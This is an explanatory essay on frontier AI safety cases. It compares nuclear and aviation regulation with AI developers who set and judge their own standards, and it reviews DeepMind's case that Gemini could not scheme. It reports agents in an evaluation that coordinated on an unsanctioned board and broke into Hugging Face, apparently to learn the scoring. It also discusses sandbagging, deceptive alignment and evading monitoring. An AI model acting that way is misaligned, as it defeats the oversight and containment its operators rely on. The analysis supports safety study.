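# Safety engineers on AI developers judging their own safety cases

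## Who writes, sets and judges safety arguments in regulated industries and in AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Nuclear operators, railways, oil companies and armed forces have written safety cases for decades, and researchers and developers are now adapting the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Safety cases come from safety assurance, the engineering discipline of establishing justified confidence that a system's risks are low enough. Some specialists in this discipline, chiefly Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, object to how AI developers have adopted safety cases. In a regulated industry, the company that builds or runs a dangerous system usually writes the safety case, while someone else decides how safe the system has to be and whether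 the case succeeds. AI developers largely do all three themselves.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators had previously written detailed rules for companies to follow. Now the regulator set a goal, and the company worked out how to meet it and argued that it had. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a complicated plant know it best, and that detailed rules fall behind a technology that changes fast. Offshore oil production adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends them to AI developers and governments for much the same reasons: they leave the choice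 of methods open and draw on the companies' own expertise.

### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells its inspectors to look for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for inspectors, uses reactor fuel as an example. The claim is that the fuel stays intact, and so keeps radioactive fission products in, during normal running and foreseeable faults. An argument links the claim to the facts. It might be that the fuel fails only above a certain temperature, and that the reactor stays well below it even if a pump stops. The evidence would include temperature calculations, reports validating the computer code that produced them, test results and operating records.

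A defeater is a stated doubt that would undermine a claim unless someone answers it. For example, a claim about reactor fuel might rest entirely on tests of fresh fuel, when the fuel in the reactor has been irradiated for years. The operator can test old fuel, change the design, or narrow the claim to fuel below a certain age. Until it does one of these, the claim lacks support, however many tests it has run on fresh fuel. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) want people from outside the company to help search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

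The doubts usually concern hazards, which are potential sources of harm, such as a fuel pipe that runs beside hot metal. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is, and engineers often define it as the product of the two. A risk threshold is the level above which someone must act on a risk and below which they may accept it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a threshold for AI of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people.

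Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers express as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator that has met every numerical limit must still take a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. A nuclear safety case must therefore show both that radiation exposures fall within the legal limits and that nothing more could reasonably be done to reduce the risk. The second is a matter of judgement, so the result depends a good deal on who judges it.

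### Three jobs in nuclear power and aviation

It helps to separate three jobs: writing the argument, setting the pass mark, and deciding whether the argument passes.

The operator of a British nuclear site writes its own safety case. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes a safety case as "written and owned by a dutyholder", meaning the organisation responsible for the site. ONR wants the people who will use the case to help prepare it, and tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation or format. For the more hazardous activities, a licensee may also need an assessment by staff independent of those who wrote the case, according to ONR's guidance on safety documentation.

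Parliament and ONR set the standard that an operator's safety case must meet. Parliament set the ALARP duty, and ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every site licence, one of which requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Inspectors use ONR's published *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* to assess the case, so an operator can see in advance what they will look for.

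ONR also decides whether a project may proceed. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) describes hold points, stages that a licensee may not pass without permission. They typically include the first structural concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, the arrival of nuclear fuel on site, and the reactor's first self-sustaining chain reaction. At each one the licensee submits a safety case, and the work goes ahead only if ONR finds the case adequate. An applicant refused a licence has no statutory right of appeal, though it can ask for a review of the process or go to court. ONR recovers its costs from the companies it regulates, but they cannot choose their regulator.

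American aircraft certification divides the work similarly, although it relies more on written rules than on one overarching argument. Under part 21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, the formal approval of a design. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the FAA's airworthiness standards, and the FAA decides whether it does. Software has its own standard, DO-178C. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the standard requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, which gives the FAA and its European counterpart records to audit.

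Reactor operators and aircraft makers normally write their own safety arguments, so an AI company that does the same is following ordinary practice. The dispute is over who sets the standard those arguments must meet and who judges whether they meet it.

### The same jobs at AI developers

By late 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a safety framework, a developer's own policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. Buhl and colleagues found that the frameworks of that time shared a basic structure. Each identifies dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds above which a model needs more safeguards, explains how the company will measure the capabilities, and outlines the available safeguards. Each company therefore sets the standard its models must meet and can change it.

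Under a framework of this kind, the implied argument for release is that the model is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, because it stayed below the thresholds in capability evaluations (tests of what it can do). Buhl and colleagues note that this argument falls short of a safety case. It shows that the developer followed its own policy, but in a safety case the developer would also have to justify that policy by explaining why a model just under the threshold is safe enough to release as planned. A nuclear operator has much less of this to justify, because the limits are set by law.

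The developer also decides how much proof is enough. Barrett and colleagues compare frontier AI with aircraft software and car electronics, which have the standards DO-178C and ISO 26262. Such standards can tie the amount of assurance work to the level of risk, so an engineer writing braking software can look up how rigorous to be. Frontier AI has no comparable standard, so developers must determine for themselves "how much safety assurance is enough".

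Barrett and colleagues expect company executives, some with little technical background, to make the decision. Buhl and colleagues recommend a fuller process, in which an independent party reviews the case before it reaches the board or a regulator. Kierans and colleagues found in 2025 that the companies themselves, or evaluators under contract to them, did most of the safety checks on these systems. The European Union's AI Act imposes obligations on the makers of the largest general-purpose models, but these fall short of type certification, in which an outside authority approves or rejects each design.

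| Job | UK nuclear site | US aircraft design | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the argument | Licensee | Manufacturer | Developer |
| Sets the pass mark | Parliament and ONR | FAA | Developer, in its safety framework |
| Decides whether it passes | ONR | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's staff | Developer's executives or board |

### Where the regulated industries failed

The last entry in the aircraft column shows why the older industries should not be idealised, and so does a case from Britain's armed forces. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct, and the design flaws behind this went back decades. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review*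 (2009).

The Nimrod had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. So there was an author, a customer who could refuse the work, and an outside check. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", the fatal one among them, and deliberately kept the scale of this from its customer. The ministry's team signed the work off without reading the reports carefully, and afterwards graded the fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without having read any of BAE's reports. (BAE's response, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource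 Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, was that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined".)

Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a shared assumption that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway. Eight years after the review, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that the handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, and that very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the safety case existed. The review recommended taking such work back from industry and giving it to the armed services and their regulator. That remedy fits AI awkwardly, because a company that trains a model and also runs it for customers is both manufacturer and operator, and should know its own system. The failure of the independent check,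 in which QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser but contributed little beyond a signature, applies more directly to AI.

The FAA let Boeing employees, known as "authorized representatives", do some of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) listed their "inherent conflicts of interest" among five main concerns in its preliminary findings. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had failed to class MCAS as safety-critical, which reduced the attention it received. The preliminary findings, in a passage quoted by Good Morning America, linked this to a wish to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. The FAA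 sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

In September 2020 the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure produced the committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. They blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and attributed it to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee thought this made matters worse, because it meant an aircraft could satisfy the rules and still crash twice in five months.

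A five-member expert panel, the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), was less critical. It examined the same programme and judged the process effective, as reported in FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*, but it found some of the assumptions behind certification outdated and asked for reforms. Both bodies wanted changes to the system but differed over how much of it needed rebuilding.

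### Whether safety cases work

Two disasters cannot settle whether safety cases work, and better evidence is scarce. Buhl and colleagues, who want AI developers to adopt safety cases, concede that there is "little empirical evidence" for their efficacy. They add that practitioners mostly think the method works and that better evidence is hard to produce. Serious accidents are rare, and nobody runs a matching set of reactors without safety cases for comparison. Habli and colleagues at the University of York, a centre of research on the method, also accept that industries adopt safety cases on "face validity", meaning that the approach looks as if it should work. Both admissions come from advocates, so they deserve some weight, and they limit what anyone can claim for the nuclear model as a template for AI.

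The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She argued in 2011 that they invite confirmation bias, because engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and read ambiguous results in its favour. She proposed that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about military safety cases, which he found tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies". He also criticised their auditors for examining process but not substance.

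Leveson's objection applies to whoever writes the safety argument, nuclear operators as much as AI companies. Having a separate judge partly addresses it, provided that the judge reads the case and can reject it. A developer that also sets the standard and makes the decision has to rely on its own staff to challenge the case, and they may share the author's reasons for wanting it approved.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" in the same speech, but he wanted them shorter and renamed "Risk Cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. ONR now reprints his list of safety-case failings in an appendix to its inspectors' guide. When ONR rewrote that guide in 2026, after a government review had called for simpler safety cases, it was still trying to get operators away from documents "produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process".

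## Khlaaf's argument that developers should not set their own safety standard, and the replies

Leveson worried about engineers who set out to confirm that their own system is safe. Heidy Khlaaf objects to an earlier step, when AI developers decide how safe their system has to be. Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear and other safety-critical systems, and at OpenAI. In 2022 she and several OpenAI staff published a hazard analysis for language models that write code. She later wrote about nuclear regulation with the engineer Sofia Guerra, in response to AI companies' hopes of drawing five to fifty gigawatts of extra power from nuclear energy by 2028.

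Khlaaf made her case in *Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate*, an opinion article published in *Nature* on 22 September 2026. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, high-risk industries "from aviation to banking" answer to independent overseers and face meaningful penalties, and Khlaaf wants the same for AI companies. The banking comparison is apt because regulators set the minimum capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. A bank calculates its own capital but cannot lower the minimum if it falls short, whereas an AI developer that misses a limit in its own safety framework can loosen that limit.

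Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, make the full argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). The paper is about military uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but most of the reasoning applies to civilian uses too.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, went on to develop commercial nuclear power, and pioneered probabilistic risk analysis. Starr considered the likelihood of an accident and the number of people it would kill to be scientific questions, but he considered how much of that risk people should bear in return for electricity to be a question of public policy. He thought technologists in a democracy should only estimate the risk, and he regarded experts who also decided how much was acceptable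 as a sign of an autocratic society.

Starr proposed figures for nuclear power. His upper bound was about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, which he equated with the ordinary risks of daily life. He thought designers should aim for 10⁻⁸, or one death a year for every 100 million people. The passage, as Khlaaf and West quote it, converts this to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but the correct figure is 0.01. For the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the upper bound would allow about 34,000 deaths a year and the design target three or four.

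Both figures measure individual risk, the chance that any one person dies in a given year. Societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people at once, and the one-in-ten-million threshold that Buhl and colleagues sketched for AI measures this risk. Starr thought that autocracies and armed forces rely too heavily on societal risk because they care most about preserving the regime, and that democracies use both measures. Khlaaf and West see the same overreliance on societal risk in American AI policy, which emphasizes military competition with China.

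Using Starr this way is somewhat awkward because he was himself a technologist recommending a number, and elected politicians seldom choose such numbers directly. Khlaaf and West describe the American process as a combination of elected representatives, regulators and expert consensus, which is much less than a public vote. Their argument still supports the weaker claim that whoever picks the threshold should answer to the public and should not profit from a lax one. A company's executives meet neither condition, however careful they are.

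### What a safety case can establish

Once a threshold exists, engineers can turn it into targets for specific equipment. They often express these targets as safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how often a safety function may fail when needed.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
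| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the chance of failure. Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel reaches a dangerous level once every ten years, and the regulator tolerates an explosion no more than once in 50,000 years. The shut-off valve must then cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which is a SIL 3 requirement. The safety case comes last, as the argument that this valve, in this plant, meets SIL 3.

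Khlaaf and West accuse AI developers of combining these steps. Google DeepMind's framework described "a robustness target set based on a safety case", so the target comes from the same safety case that is supposed to meet it. Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" that its models would not autonomously try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. The claim included no probability and no definition of "catastrophe", "undermine" or "autonomously", so an outsider could not say what evidence would refute it.

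Deriving a target for one safeguard is normal engineering when a threshold for the whole plant already exists, as it did for the valve. The complaint about Google DeepMind depends on the lack of a public threshold for AI. Without one, the company's target could rest only on its own view of what was acceptable. Khlaaf and West make a similar criticism of fellow safety engineers Habli and colleagues. They object that the *BIG Argument* also gives no concrete thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to decide what risk is acceptable.

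Some people suggest a simpler threshold, that AI systems taking over human work should do as well as the average person. Khlaaf and West reject this because AI systems fail unpredictably and in ways that people do not. That is a good reason not to infer safety from an average score on a task. It is a weaker objection to comparing outcomes, such as deaths per mile driven, because that comparison would count unfamiliar failures as well as familiar ones.

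### How much testing a threshold takes

Engineers can also use a numerical threshold to work out how much evidence they need. Suppose a safety function fails with probability p each time, and engineers run n independent trials under realistic conditions. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they see none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for large n. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. Getting it below 1 in 10,000, where SIL 4 begins, takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails.

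Realistic, independent trials of a chatbot's safeguards are hard to arrange. Thirty thousand rewordings of one dangerous request are not independent trials, and real attackers look for whatever wording works. The developer must also restart the count for each new version of the model, unless it can argue that the old results carry over.

A benchmark score gives the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, while a safety integrity level (SIL) describes how often one specified safety function fails in the conditions where it has to operate. A score of 99% therefore doesn't place a model at the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, although the figures can look equivalent. Most wrong answers on a benchmark would hurt nobody, but a model could score 99.9% and make all its mistakes in the one situation that matters. The think tank New Lines Institute (2026) observed that language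 models' benchmark scores had risen without matching guarantees of reliability in real use. Khlaaf told the magazine eco@work that AI's persistent accuracy problems make it unsuitable for safety-critical work. Each new model brings new accuracy figures, so the missing guarantees are the more durable part of her case.

Testing alone could not show that a reactor meets Starr's target of 10⁻⁸, so nuclear engineers combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and sensors in a fault tree, a diagram of which failures together lead to an accident. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so perhaps no developer could show that it had met a strict public threshold for AI. Khlaaf and West would probably accept that result for weapons and critical infrastructure, where they think current models do not belong. Such a threshold would be less helpful to anyone who wants a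 usable standard for chatbots already on sale.

### Whether a general-purpose model can have a safety case

Khlaaf and West also object to what AI developers mean by safety. In engineering, safety means keeping a system from harming people, the environment or important assets. They argue that AI companies now use the word to mean alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended) and capabilities (what it could do or help someone do). Neither covers harm that a system can cause while working as its makers specified. One of their examples is an Israeli military algorithm that used data from phone masts to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect. It did not account for people whose phones were switched off or children who had no phone. An analyst could find that hazard by asking what the estimate was for, but a test of general ability would miss it.

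They add that the newer meaning has made safety easier to dismiss. In 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety", though safety engineers help make power plants reliable.

Khlaaf and West argue that no one can assess the safety of a model in general, because hazards depend on how the model is used. Similarly, the FAA certifies particular aircraft designs and has no procedure for certifying vehicles of every kind. If they are right, a safety case for a general-purpose model makes no sense.

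Joshua Clymer and other AI safety researchers offer an answer in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). Their safety case covers a whole deployment: the model, the software and safeguards around it, and the setting in which people use it. The developer states which outcomes would be unacceptable, then argues that the deployment will not produce them. This limits the case to specified harms instead of specified uses. A developer cannot list everything that people will ask a chatbot, but it can try to show that the chatbot will not give anyone substantial help with making a biological weapon, whatever they ask.

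The car industry offers a partial precedent. ISO 26262, the standard for car electronics, lets a supplier develop a component before it knows which vehicle will use it. The supplier states the conditions of use it assumed, and the carmaker has to check that they hold. An AI developer could do the same for a hospital that builds a product on its model. This works less well for a public chatbot, because no carmaker-like company exists to check the developer's assumptions. Clymer's approach still gives the developer something definite to argue about, but it covers only the harms on its list, so a model that passes could still be unsafe for reading X-rays.

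### Misuse and loss of control as hazards

The harms on these lists are usually misuse, such as help with weapons, and loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. Khlaaf and West call much of this speculative and say these concerns are not hazards or failure modes "as traditionally defined". They point out that people have always misused technology and that governments dealt with nuclear proliferation and cybercrime before foundation models existed.

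Their own definitions are broader than this suggests. They define safety to include preventing harm "due to the system intent itself", and they count security among the properties that a safety-critical system needs. Under these definitions, a model that helps someone attack a power station or disobeys its operator is a potential source of harm like any other, provided that the analyst specifies the system and the setting. Some assurance researchers already accept that deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, is a hazard.

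In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident made the word "speculative" harder to defend. The independent evaluator METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

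Khlaaf answered, in a Bloomberg article that the AI Now Institute quotes, that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" well before the agents reached Hugging Face's data. Her colleague Boyan Milanov also blamed AI companies for not following standard security practice.

They may well be right, but an engineer who says that a known precaution would have prevented an accident has accepted that the hazard was real. The break-in supports both Khlaaf's charge that AI companies neglect basic engineering and, equally, AI safety researchers' earlier warnings that agents might work together towards goals nobody gave them. It is much less clear how long ordinary containment will hold as agents get better at finding flaws in it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, mentions agents that have broken out of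 test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, and lists "enforceable containment" among the gaps in regulation.

Khlaaf is even more sceptical of claims that AI will wipe out humanity. According to the AI Now Institute, she told CNN in September 2026 that such claims have to be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." The break-in provides little evidence for or against extinction, but the narrower prediction that agents would get out of their test environments was falsifiable and came true.

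### Standards that developers can change

The plainest evidence for Khlaaf's view is that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a standard it had set for itself, an industry-leading safety guarantee for new model releases. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company as saying that, with AI advancing so rapidly, it did not feel "that it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if its competitors were pressing ahead.

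Anthropic's reason has some force, because a company that holds back alone may lose ground to a less careful rival, and the public then gains nothing from its restraint. But the standard changed because of what competitors were doing. Anthropic's explanation did not depend on the models having become safer or on the public having agreed to bear more risk. By contrast, a British nuclear operator has the same 36 licence conditions even if its rivals cut corners.

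The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each.

Defenders of self-set standards usually appeal to expertise and speed, as the advocates of nuclear safety cases did. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* accepts that these gave a reasonable case for letting the companies lead. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised governments that they would keep to their frameworks, and early US state laws also rely on those frameworks. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier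 AI safety is still inside the companies. Starr's division of labour also leaves the measuring of risks to technologists. Expertise and speed are good reasons for developers to measure the risks and write the safety arguments, but they do not explain why a company should decide how many deaths are acceptable.

Khlaaf's position is harder to defend for the period before public thresholds exist. Khlaaf and West want legislators, judges and civil society to agree on thresholds, and concede that this can take years or decades. Lessons from other industries could shorten the work. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for them in food and pharmaceuticals as well as nuclear energy and aviation. Britain has not yet done this work. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks" at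 the top of its list of gaps. Until those are defined, a developer's own limit is probably better than none, as long as nobody mistakes it for a public one.

Thomas proposes a compromise borrowed from financial regulation, in which the AI industry would write binding rules under government oversight. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the biggest AI companies were working on their own standards body, as eNCA reported in *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Milanov, in an article listed by the AI Now Institute, dismissed the industry's calls for regulation as attempts to set its own standards. Unless a government could reject the rules, a joint body would only replace several self-set standards with one. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that OpenAI's former safety lead went further and called for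 regulation on the nuclear model, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a frontier model's release.

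## What assurance engineers find in AI safety cases, and how AI safety researchers reply

Khlaaf and West doubt that a general-purpose model can have a safety case. Other safety engineers think it can, but say AI developers and the researchers who advise them are building safety cases the wrong way.

### Arguing from tests at release

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines the safety cases that AI companies, non-profits and the UK AI Security Institute have sketched since 2024. Many of these sketches begin once the model exists. The developer tests it, finds nothing dangerous and concludes that it is safe to release. Makers of aircraft engines also run tests, on bird strikes for instance, but because passing tests isn't enough to show that an engine is safe, they argue mainly from decisions they made throughout its development.

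For a language model, such decisions include whether to remove material about weapons from the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people cannot read. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York want the safety case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. The developer would record each hazard, how it addressed the hazard, and how much risk remained. They mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. A safety engineer would call the remainder "residual risk", which a designated "risk owner" would have to accept or pay to reduce further.

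They warn that without this record, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in nuclear power and aviation, and that developers lose this justification if they use the name without the methods.

The comparison with engines has a weakness, because an engineer can calculate what a thicker fan blade will withstand, but nobody can calculate from training data how a model will behave. Good decisions during development are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine, and a developer would still need the tests.

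Feakins and colleagues differ from Khlaaf on which dangers count. Their worked example treats deceptive alignment and a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as hazardous events, and sets out controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various systems, so the example shows how to lay out such an argument but not whether any developer could complete one.

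They also have trouble assessing the risk of human extinction, because if its severity is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases this problem, but it doesn't on its own, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk. A developer would have to take every available precaution, including not building the model. For ALARP to help, someone must first put a finite value on the harm, which is the sort of judgement Khlaaf wants to keep away from developers.

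### Google DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) examines that case line by line. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review.

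The reviewers used a method that the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Each step should be deductive, so if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The author records every defeater and either answers it or accepts it as a residual risk. Reviewers ask whether each piece of evidence would fit the opposite conclusion equally well, and they may write a counter-case, a structured argument against the original.

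DeepMind's argument has a simple form:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind also doesn't have to prove that the model has good goals, which would be harder, and it is enough for the model to lack either ability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed real stealth and a 10% chance that they missed real awareness. If the two errors are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is 1%. But the errors may share a cause. A model that was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, could fail both sets of tests, and the chance could then be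 as high as 10%.

### Harm without stealth

The first premise depends on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. DeepMind's diagram labels the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it.

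They answered by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed, even though nobody in either company was hiding anything.

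These examples count against the first premise no matter how badly Gemini did in the tests, because if severe harm doesn't require stealth, a lack of stealth can't rule it out. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

The main claim of DeepMind's paper covers any severe harm by a misaligned model, so both accidents are relevant to it, although someone defending DeepMind could reply that most of the paper concerns deliberate scheming. The accidents are also relevant to scheming, because if an undisguised mistake can get through ordinary checks and cost billions, a saboteur may only need to make a harmful change look like a mistake.

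The reviewers also described ways for an AI to cause harm without either ability. In one, a security engineer under time pressure gives an AI tool broad access to the company's code. The tool writes a patch that passes its tests but contains a subtle weakness, and outside attackers find it. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind strengthen its argument by showing that Gemini has neither ability, but that would not rule out this kind of accident.

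Such mistakes are familiar in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. The requirements were wrong, or engineers had missed a hazard, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Better tests of Gemini would likewise not correct a mistaken account of how it could do harm.

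### What the tests supported

For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without an ability would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 50% of the time, because it was sandbagging or lacked some unrelated skill. A failure is then 1.9 times as likely if the ability is missing. Someone who was 50% confident that the ability was missing should become about 66% confident after seeing a failure. The reviewers gave verbal ratings instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlapped.

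| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than humans on those tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the situational-awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

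The evidence moderately supports narrow claims about the tests and weakly supports the claims that matter for deployment. The stealth tests covered abilities such as concealing actions and evading monitoring, but only two of the five meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. The tasks also mostly ran in a single session, while a model in daily use may learn about its situation from memory, tools and documents.

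A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The reviewers objected that DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but offered no argument for ruling it out.

### Three counter-cases

According to the first counter-case, these evaluations cannot support DeepMind's conclusion, partly for a reason that applies to any set of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby say that black-box methods, which examine what a system does without explaining how it works, deliver "very low confidence". They say that, for extreme risks, critical systems need failure rates such as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

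An AI developer could collect about three billion hours of operation in four months by running a million copies of a model at once. Making those hours representative of real use is harder, because the model may behave differently when it has new tools or recognises a test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require a thorough understanding of the internal design of critical components in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Nobody yet has that understanding of a large neural network.

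The assurance engineers recommend putting a simpler, well-understood guard around a component that nobody can fully check. A reactor's protection system, for example, monitors a few quantities such as temperature and pressure, and doesn't need a detailed picture of the core. Their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) calls for "safe use of AI" in place of "safe AI". Guards work best when checking an answer is easier than producing it, which is true of a reactor's temperature but less often of a long piece of software or a research plan.

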